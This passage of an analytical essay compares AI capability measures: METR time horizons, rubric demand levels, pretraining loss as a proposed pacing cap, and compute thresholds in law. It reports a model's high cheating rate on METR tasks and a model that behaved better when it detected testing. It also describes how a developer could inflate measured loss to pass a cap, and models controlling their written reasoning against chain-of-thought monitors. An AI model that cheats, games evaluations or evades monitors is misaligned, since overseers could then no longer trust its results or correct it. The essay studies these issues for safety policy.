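Changing the link function changes the gaps between models in the ECI, but it matters much less here as long as the suite has plenty of tasks close to h in length. Any reasonable curve will then cross 50% near the task length at which the model actually succeeds half the time, and that length is measured in minutes with a clock.

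### What doubles when the horizon doubles

Because minutes form a ratio scale, the horizon's doubling time is the same whether the horizon is measured in minutes or hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158, from METR's fit to models since 2023.

The doubling time would also be the same if METR had timed people who were slower by the same factor on every task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the human times matter. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger workers. If it did, tasks that would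 take an average worker ten times as long might have taken METR's workers only eight times as long. Each real doubling of the horizon would then be measured as 0.9 of a doubling, and the true doubling time would be a tenth shorter than measured.

A doubling of the time horizon doesn't show that capability has doubled. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty, roughly as 10^(difficulty − ability). He can recall a multiplication table faster than a child can work it out, but he might need weeks with a textbook to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer far sooner. Few people would conclude that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. If Lewis is right, ability rises by the same amount each time the horizon doubles, so exponential growth in the horizon reflects only steady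 growth in ability.

Psychological research gives Lewis some support. Completion times tend to follow a lognormal distribution, and in a common statistical model, a person's ability multiplies or divides the time a task takes. Lewis also points out that METR's engineers were about ten times faster than its contractors on tasks taken from METR's code. A task's length therefore depends on the kind of worker doing it.

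He also shows that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the raw score, the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, with about 6 percentage points per doubling of the horizon. The same results therefore look roughly like a straight line when plotted as scores and an exponential when plotted as minutes. This is weaker evidence for the logarithm than it seems, because it depends on the mix of tasks. METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of length. If they were spread evenly over minutes instead, the raw score would rise roughly linearly with the horizon itself.

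Lewis compares two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, which had one of 719 minutes. If ability is proportional to the horizon, this gain of 426 minutes exceeds all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis partly concedes that the comparison is unfair, since on the 80% horizon the gain was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress.

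Any quantity that more than doubles gains more than its entire previous total, and nobody finds this absurd in a bank balance. It seems absurd for ability because we feel that one new version can't be such a large step, which already assumes something about the size of steps. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was 1.3 doublings, but this figure is uncertain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the bottom of that interval, the gain over Opus 4.5 would be less than half an hour. Lewis is right that a doubling of task time is not evidence of a doubling of ability, but he accepts that the numbers fit either reading.

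Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that doubling the time a task takes people does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. He used METR's 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost evenly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The size of these differences depends on Fithian's statistical model, but if 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, changing the difficulty scale cannot separate them.

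### Where short tasks meet long ones

METR's suite combines several sets of tasks. Roughly the shortest quarter are single actions that take a software engineer seconds, and most of the rest come from HCAST, a collection of longer tasks. Lewis noticed that models' scores began to rise faster once they reached about 25%, the point where the short tasks end.

He thinks the join could explain at least part of the 2024 acceleration in METR's data. A long task resembles a chain of short actions that must all succeed, so its success rate can climb steeply while the rate per action rises slowly, as exact-match scores did for long answers. A steadily improving model would then gain slowly on the short tasks and quickly on the long ones. Lewis suspects that a similar change of benchmarks caused the ECI's acceleration. If so, the two measures don't corroborate each other.

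The dates are consistent with this explanation, but also with the arrival of reasoning models. Fitting a trend to only the longer tasks would help distinguish the two explanations, although models from before 2024 completed few of those tasks.

A model can do better on some tasks, do no worse on any, and still get a shorter METR time horizon, which is the task length at which its fitted success rate is 50%. Editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed lowers its horizon by about 25%. Those failures made the fitted curve slope gently. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter length. Until METR fits a more flexible curve, small differences between horizons aren't reliable enough even to rank models.

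### How much work to hand over

For some decisions, time is the right unit regardless of what it implies about ability. For example, a manager may want to know how much work an AI agent can do before someone checks it. Hours can measure that work, since employers already pay for work by the hour, and the manager doesn't have to decide whether the agent is twice as capable as last year's.

A time horizon is measured in hours of human work. METR warns that it is not the length of time an agent can act on its own, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of five hours and works five times as fast as a person, so that it would spend one hour on a five-hour task. If its supervisor checks on it once a day, it could attempt 24 such tasks between checks and fail about half of them.

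The right success rate depends on how much damage a failure could do. The 50% horizon is usable for someone who can easily test each result and discard the bad ones, but someone whose agent could delete customers' records needs a much higher success rate and therefore much shorter tasks.

How much shorter depends on how failures arise. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. If the chance of getting through one minute is s, the chance of getting through t minutes is s^t, which we can write as

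P(success) = 0.5^(t/h).

The horizon h is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. The table applies Ord's formula and METR's curve to GPT-5.

| Success rate | Task length on METR's curve | Task length with a constant failure rate |
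|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 44 min |
| 90% | 9 min | 21 min |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 2 min |

Ord's model explains the shape of the curve and needs only one number per agent. But it overestimates GPT-5's success rate on short tasks, and it implies that tasks of the same length should be about equally risky. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts would all succeed on fewer than 2% of the tasks. The failure rate per minute may still be constant within a task, but it must differ greatly between tasks. This matters to a supervisor because repeated attempts help when the agent fails by chance, but not when it can't do the task.

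METR does not publish 99% horizons. Doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at high success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar. That would follow if α stayed the same from model to model, because the horizon at each success rate would then be a fixed fraction of h.

But α does vary, so the order of models can depend on the success rate, and a claim that one model has a longer horizon than another is incomplete unless it gives that rate. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 had the longest horizon at a 50% success rate, with 1 hour 50 minutes compared to 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. At 80%, o3 and Claude 4 Opus tied for the longest, with 20 minutes.

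A time horizon also applies only to a particular kind of work. METR finds similar exponential trends outside software but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. The people it timed started each task without background knowledge, as a new employee or freelancer would. The AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it.

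*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style forecasts with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Naam extrapolated the forecasts from ECI scores, so part of the difference may come from the extrapolation. If the ratio were constant, it would amount to a change of unit, and METR's doubling time would still apply to real work. But *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the ratio had roughly tripled since June, so the horizon on real work was doubling more slowly.

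### When models outgrew the tasks

METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, but METR (2026) acknowledged that people had completed timed attempts at only 5 of the 31 long tasks. Within weeks, models nearly saturated the new suite. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the figure to 12.0 after correcting an error in its curve fitting. In May it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. The Decoder pointed out that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. When a model completes nearly every task, no tasks remain to show where its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate depends on the assumed curve.

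Cheating then became a larger problem than length. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The model's horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The second figure is about 24 times the first, a difference equal to about 19 months of progress at one doubling every 129 days. A ratio scale doesn't determine which figure to use, so someone has to decide whether the horizon should describe what the model does or what it could do.

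METR responded to saturation with a new suite that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November. The strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports.

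Most human times in the new suite are experts' estimates rather than measured times. If experts guess 20% too low on every task, the doubling time is unaffected, but if they underestimate long tasks more than short ones, progress will look slower than it is. The claim that horizons double every 3.6 months therefore now depends on how well experts judge the length of month-long tasks relative to day-long ones.

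METR used grades for open-ended work. Its staff judged evaluations that AI models had designed and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR graded Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These grades form an ordinal scale, so they show that models improved but not how fast.

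### Rating what a task demands

Task time combines everything that makes work slow, from hard reasoning to the amount of work. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these sources of difficulty by writing 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding of other minds. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, with three example questions per level.

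In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The solver must say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate rubric covers volume. A task might consist of ten simple additions and give credit only if all are correct. It would have a higher volume than a single addition but demand the same level of quantitative reasoning.

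Zhou and colleagues had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. They then tested 15 AI models and plotted each one's success rate against the level of each demand. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds about half the time. The method resembles METR's, but it measures difficulty with a rubric instead of the time people take to complete a task.

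The profiles can explain individual failures. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the second demand exceeds its ability. This conclusion needs only an ordinal scale. If we relabel level 2 as 3 and level 4 as 40 for both the task and the model, the second demand still exceeds the ability, but the average of the four abilities changes.

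Zhou and colleagues make the stronger claim that the levels form ratio scales. Zero demand is a plausible true zero, but nothing comparable fixes the sizes of the steps. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Zhou co-authored, states that doubling the demand should halve the logarithm of the odds of success. This rule can't hold in general. A model with an 88% success rate at level 1 would have 73% at level 2 and 62% at level 4, and it would never drop below 50%. A model that started below 50% would do better on harder tasks.

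The demand levels predicted success on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods that learn directly from the question text, which is good evidence that they capture something real about difficulty. This doesn't show that the levels are evenly spaced, since a flexible predictor can learn uneven spacing from its training data. The evidence supports treating them as 18 ordinal scales with a fixed zero.

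### Levels based on the world's population

Romero and colleagues tried to give the levels a common unit by asking what share of the world's population could answer each question. If that share is p, the level is

L = −log_B(p).

With a base B of 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that 1 person in 10 can answer is at level 1, and one that 1 in 100,000 can answer is at level 5. Changing the base multiplies every level by the same number and leaves zero unchanged, so L is a ratio scale. "Level 4 is twice level 2" means that 1 in 10,000 is the square of 1 in 100. An earlier version of the formula added half a level to every question, which made L only an interval scale. Those two levels would be 4.5 and 2.5 with base 10 but 2.5 and 1.5 with base 100, so their ratio would depend on the base.

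If the rubric levels followed this scale uniformly, each step up would divide the share of people who succeed by 10 for every kind of demand. Romero and colleagues instead estimated that a step divides it by about 32 for volume, 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge. For comprehension and spatial reasoning the figure was about 1, meaning that nearly as many people would succeed on questions at higher levels as at lower ones. A model at level 3 in both volume and knowledge is therefore not equally far along on both scales, so charts that draw all 18 abilities on the same axis can be misleading.

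These figures are uncertain because nobody has given the questions to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues started from school tests, reasoning tests and similar data, described the test-takers to language models, and asked the models to estimate the worldwide success rate. To check the method, they had the models predict a whole group's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. On one set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true rates was between 0.5 and 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results correlated better with the true rates, at about 0.83. Estimating worldwide results from a school test requires a much larger extrapolation, and no one can check it in the same way.

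Even with perfect data, L would measure how rare a skill is, not how difficult it is. Roughly 1 person in 20,000 speaks Icelandic, so reading a simple Icelandic sentence would be above level 4, although children in Iceland do it easily. Rarity could still be useful for estimating how many people could already carry out a dangerous task without AI. But the scale stops at the best human. With 8 billion people and a base of 10, a task that only one person can do is at level 9.9, and a task that nobody can do has no level, so the scale can't be used to compare two models that both surpass every person.

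## Prediction loss and training compute as limits on development

Time horizons and population levels use units based on people, and both become unreliable as models surpass the people in the comparison. Prediction loss and training compute are older measures that require neither a comparison with people nor an assumed link function. Prediction loss measures how badly a model predicts text, in a unit that converts to bits, and training compute counts arithmetic operations. In late 2026 the heads of science at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about using loss as a shared limit on AI development. Several laws already use training compute to define which models they cover.

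### What a model's loss measures

Developers call a model that has only gone through pretraining a base model. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss on a text is the average of the losses on its tokens. If the text has N tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

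loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N, and perplexity = e^loss.

People also call this loss log-perplexity or cross-entropy. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so their natural logarithms add up to −4.61, the loss is 1.15 and the perplexity is 3.16. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if there were three equally likely tokens at each step.

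In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor, because good predictions allow short codes. A token to which the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so the four-token text takes 6.6 bits. Dividing a loss by ln 2, or 0.693, converts it into bits per token. On a sample of OpenAI's code, the base model of GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904 and that of GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761. At those rates, a million tokens of such code would take up 163 kilobytes with the first model and 137 with the second, a saving of 26 kilobytes that doesn't depend on the choice of curve.

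For a fixed text and tokenization, loss is therefore a ratio scale. We can measure it in bits or natural logarithms, but a loss of zero always means that the model predicted every token with certainty. No model can reach zero on real text, since even the best possible predictor could not know every name a programmer will give a variable. The lowest possible loss is unknown. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this as one of four problems with the measure that Pachocki's post itself raises. The fall from 0.904 to 0.761 removed 16% of the total loss. If the lowest possible loss is 0.5, the fall removed 35% of the avoidable loss, meaning the loss above that minimum. If the minimum is 0.7, it removed 70%. We can therefore say how much loss has fallen, but not how close models are to the lowest possible loss.

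Equal steps in loss are not equal steps in perplexity:

| Fall in loss | Bits saved per token | Perplexity | Fall in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.91 | 0.115 | 2.69 to 2.48 | 0.21 |
| 0.76 to 0.68 | 0.115 | 2.14 to 1.97 | 0.16 |

Each fall in loss divides perplexity by the same factor, 1.08. If loss fell by the same amount every year, perplexity would fall by less each year, so progress would appear to slow on a plot of perplexity. Plots of loss and perplexity would both accurately describe how well models predict the text, but neither would show whether ability was growing steadily.

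### Different texts and different tokens

A loss measures a model's performance on one text. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.8 on code and 2.0 on news articles, while model B has 0.9 and 1.7. A is better on code, but B is better on a text that is half code and half news, with a loss of 1.3 to A's 1.4. OpenAI took its test text from its own codebase and kept that text out of the training data. A developer that trained on more code would probably improve faster on such a text than on most others. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data among the things companies still adjust.

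The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, also affects the loss per token. Suppose two companies test their models on the same 10,000-character file. The first company's tokenizer cuts the file into 2,500 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.90 per token, or 2,250 in total. The second company's tokenizer cuts it into 3,600 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.65 per token, or 2,340 in total. The second model predicts the file slightly worse because its total loss is higher, even though its loss per token is much lower.

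A shared limit on prediction loss is hard to apply because companies measure loss differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would seem closer to a fixed limit than they are. Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for an unreleased model, far below any of OpenAI's. But *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

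Both problems have a remedy. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes most of the effect of the tokenizer, and several OpenAI researchers quickly replied that this would not be hard. Testing every company on the same text would remove the rest, and Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could assemble such a text fairly easily. The text would have to stay secret, because a model could memorise it if its developer trained on it.

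### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and models began to do research-level mathematics at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects models in that range to be harder to audit and better at detecting when someone is testing them.

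He therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Companies would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour, and would then set the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

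OpenAI could reach the window soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI also has an internal model, excluded from the fit, with a loss of 0.732. Starting from that model, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four months at the recent rate. At the earlier rate, reaching 0.70 would take almost a year and a half.

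The acceleration also appears in perplexity, which by a rough calculation fell a little over six times as fast after the break as before it. But perplexity here measures prediction of OpenAI's code, and capability may not have sped up by the same factor. According to METR's analysis, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the capability index did not speed up by that factor.

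The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small. It also notes that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the text exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. Progress up to GPT-4o would then look smaller than it was, which would exaggerate the contrast with 2026 but wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

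Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, a serious problem for anyone choosing a limit. The fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would save as many bits per token as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but we can't infer from that what the new models could do. Pachocki's window extrapolates from recent progress. Researchers had earlier found that some abilities appear at a particular loss, but they could locate those thresholds only after models had crossed them.

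Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards to pass each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the essay calls perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". The essay ties the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do, but doesn't give a number, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty.

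### When loss and the index disagree about order

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued against using it alone as a limit. His main evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

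| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on the index. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage that loss measures. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also all have losses of about 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

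GPT-4.5 and o3 are harder to reconcile with the proposal. GPT-4.5 is better at predicting text, with a loss of 0.876 compared with 0.902 for o3, but it scores 137 on the index and o3 scores 149. No permitted rescaling of loss can reproduce these scores, because permitted rescalings preserve order and would always give GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, the higher score. Changing the index's assumed curve, a link function that all benchmarks share, would also be very unlikely to reverse a 12-point lead.

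A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Anthropic's data may contain a second, much smaller reversal. Claude Opus 5.5 has a higher loss than an internal model from August 2026 (0.243 versus 0.238) but also a higher index score (177.4 versus 175.8). That difference could easily be noise.

The two measures still move together over longer periods. Between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell from 0.904 to 0.761 and the index rose from 127 to 176.4. The measures diverge when a company improves its later training without building a better base model, as OpenAI did for years. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-5.2 has almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was released nearly three years earlier. A limit set in 2023 on how low loss could go would have allowed almost all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

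In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how fast models would still improve under such a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models, index scores at a fixed base-model perplexity rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether perplexity was measured on code, web pages or a mixture of pretraining data. If leading companies' models follow the same pattern, a cap would at most halve the pace of improvement. Ivanov is unsure that they do, particularly if a cap led the companies to put all their effort into post-training. The 52% also compares rates of gain on the index, so it depends on equal differences in index score representing equal gains in capability. The reversal between GPT-4.5 and o3 does not depend on this.

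According to Kaplan, loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. If a base model's loss is very low, its developer has good reason to expect a capable model and can prepare stricter tests before training it further. A rule could therefore use a low loss as a reason to add precautions. It shouldn't use a high loss as a reason to skip them, because the finished model may still be dangerous.

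### Raising the loss on purpose

A company that wanted to stay within a limit could make its models look worse at prediction than they are. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its loss is infinite on any text with a Z in it.

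Auditors would notice that, but a developer could make a subtler change. It could alter a model to give 1% of the tokens in the test text a hundredth of their original probability. The loss would rise by about 0.01 × ln 100, or 0.046. A model with a true loss of 0.66 would then measure about 0.71 and meet a required minimum of 0.70. The developer could reverse the change whenever it used the model.

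Companies might also distort the measure without meaning to cheat. 机器之心 lists examples from Kaplan, such as changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, adding other training objectives, or letting the format of the test text drift from that of the training data. Each could worsen the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues add that it may be unclear what counts as gaming when a company has a legitimate reason to train for something other than predicting the next token.

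Kaplan argues that the index is harder to game because customers care about what it measures. No customer pays for a low pretraining loss, so a company could raise it with almost no harm to its business. To lower its index score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. The argument is persuasive for released models but less so for a model a company keeps for its own research, since outsiders can't compare that model's scores with its behaviour. Davidmanheim, who is otherwise critical of the proposal, thinks the loss of a base model is harder to game than most plausible alternatives.

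### Moving the risk into later training

Kaplan also expects a cap on loss to lead companies to use smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning. They might even add next-token prediction to that later stage, where the cap does not apply. He thinks this approach could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each with its own tasks and rewards. A flaw in one of them can teach a model to pursue a high score by means its developers did not want, and such flaws matter more when reinforcement learning is heavier.

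In support, Anthropic released results from an automated audit of four models that went through the same later training. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Claude Haiku 5.5, with the weakest base model, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison is also indirect, because a cap would produce models with a weaker base and heavier later training, whereas these four all had the same later training.

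OpenAI researchers found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes chain-of-thought monitoring less useful. Kaplan accepts the finding and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning better than earlier models. But he also expects better base models to produce better monitors, and concludes that limiting only pretraining would be riskier overall.

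This disagreement affects how damaging the reversal between GPT-4.5 and o3 is. Stopping GPT-4.5 first was a mistake if the cap is meant to limit what models can do. A cap meant to keep their reasoning visible should instead compare how much each model can do without writing anything down. GPT-4.5 might be ahead on that measure, because much of o3's lead comes from long written reasoning. Pachocki ties his limits to monitoring, so this is the more charitable reading of his proposal. But a direct test of what models can do without visible reasoning would serve that purpose better than loss.

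Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved people remain. Evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to this arrangement. If each measure had its own limit, a developer would have to stop at whichever limit it reached first, and nobody would need to convert one measure into another, even if they ranked models differently.

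### The case for a cap on loss

Supporters of loss know that it does not capture the effects of later training, and Pachocki lists this among its problems. They argue that loss summarises a wide range of abilities in one number and, unlike a benchmark, does not run out of hard questions. It might also reveal abilities that nobody has thought to test for, and a company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for many schemes to pace AI development. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that comparisons between companies can wait, because changes within one company's series of models matter most at first.

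Larsen and colleagues support even a simple version of the cap if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect the worst gaming to be noticeable and think companies could amend the standard over time. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the cap was in force, without using them in larger models. Someone could steal those methods, or the companies could apply them all at once when the cap was lifted.

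At the rate of loss reduction since February 2026, a year of unused progress would lower loss by 0.156, almost twice the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A cap might therefore replace a steep but continuous decline with a flat year followed by a sudden drop. Larsen and colleagues still think the delay would probably be worthwhile because it would give people more time to prepare, but they would prefer a cap that also restricted research on training methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, considers limits on AI research essential and would rather cap compute than loss.

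### Compute thresholds in law

As passed in 2024, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their threshold for frontier models at 10^26. Training compute is measured on a ratio scale, so the states' threshold is ten times the European one.

Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb. Predicting a token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each. A model with a trillion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. An inspector could also check the total from the hardware. If 20,000 chips can each carry out 10^15 operations a second and spend 40% of their time on useful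 work, they reach 10^26 operations in 145 days.

Compute has practical advantages over loss. A developer can calculate it before training starts, so companies can know in advance whether a law based on compute will apply to them. It also doesn't depend on a test text or a tokenizer. But compute measures what goes into a model, and the same amount produces a better model each time training methods improve.

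Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. Matching this year's 10^26-operation model would then take about 3.3 × 10^25 operations next year and less than 10^25 in a little over two years. A new model that used 8 × 10^25 operations would be below the American threshold even if it were stronger than an inefficient old model that used 2 × 10^26 and was above it. Compute can therefore rank models differently from capability, just as loss can rank them differently from the index.

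Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that this is already a problem. On 4 December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used fewer than 10^26 operations, many of them far fewer. Kaplan thinks training methods have improved so quickly that compute is now a much poorer guide to a model's capability than loss is. He also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, even with no limit on the pace of its research.

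Since June 2026, according to 机器之心, Anthropic has called for a lower threshold of 10^25. If the compute needed did fall to a third each year, that change would keep the law current for about two more years, but it would also bring in weaker models that used a lot of compute. Someone at METR who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, gave a similar reason for preferring perplexity to compute alone: much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

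Total compute still matters to a company's progress, because the company needs enormous amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A threshold for a single training run doesn't cover most of the experiments. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. That plot would show how much of the fall in loss in 2026 came from larger training runs, which a compute threshold could detect, and how much came from better methods, which it would not.

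## What kind of scale each safety decision needs

Training compute, prediction loss and capability indexes can rank the same models differently, so anyone who writes a safety rule has to choose among them. One way to choose is to start from the decision. A developer uses a model's test score to decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or keep training. The developer cares about how those actions turn out, so the score is useful only as evidence about that.

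### Expected cost

Let x be the score, and let θ be the danger that the model really poses, such as its chance of breaking into a hospital's network. For each action a, let cost(a, θ) be a number for how bad the result is when the danger is θ. (Statisticians call this number a loss, but it has nothing to do with prediction loss.) The developer doesn't know θ, but can estimate how likely each value is for a model that scores x. The best action is the one with the lowest expected cost:

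E[cost(a, θ) | x] = Σ cost(a, θ) × P(θ | x), summed over the possible values of θ.

The score and the losses need different kinds of scale. If we square every score, a 60 becomes 3,600, and whatever we knew about models that scored 60 now applies to models that score 3,600. The probabilities don't change, and neither does the best action.

Costs need more than a ranking, because their average depends on the size of the gaps between them. Suppose that releasing a model brings a 10% chance of a severe incident and otherwise no harm, while guarding it brings a small but certain cost. If we label no harm 0, the small cost 1 and the severe incident 5, releasing has an expected cost of 0.5 and is better than guarding. Relabeling the severe incident 50 keeps the three outcomes in the same order but raises the expected cost of releasing to 5, which makes guarding better.

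This is the argument for choosing metrics by the consequences they track. The consequences must be measured on an interval scale, but the score only has to carry information about them. A smooth rise in the score or a convenient unit matters only if it helps to estimate θ. Perrier makes the related point that the tools of reliability engineering and quantitative risk analysis require variables with known scale types.

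### A yes-or-no gate

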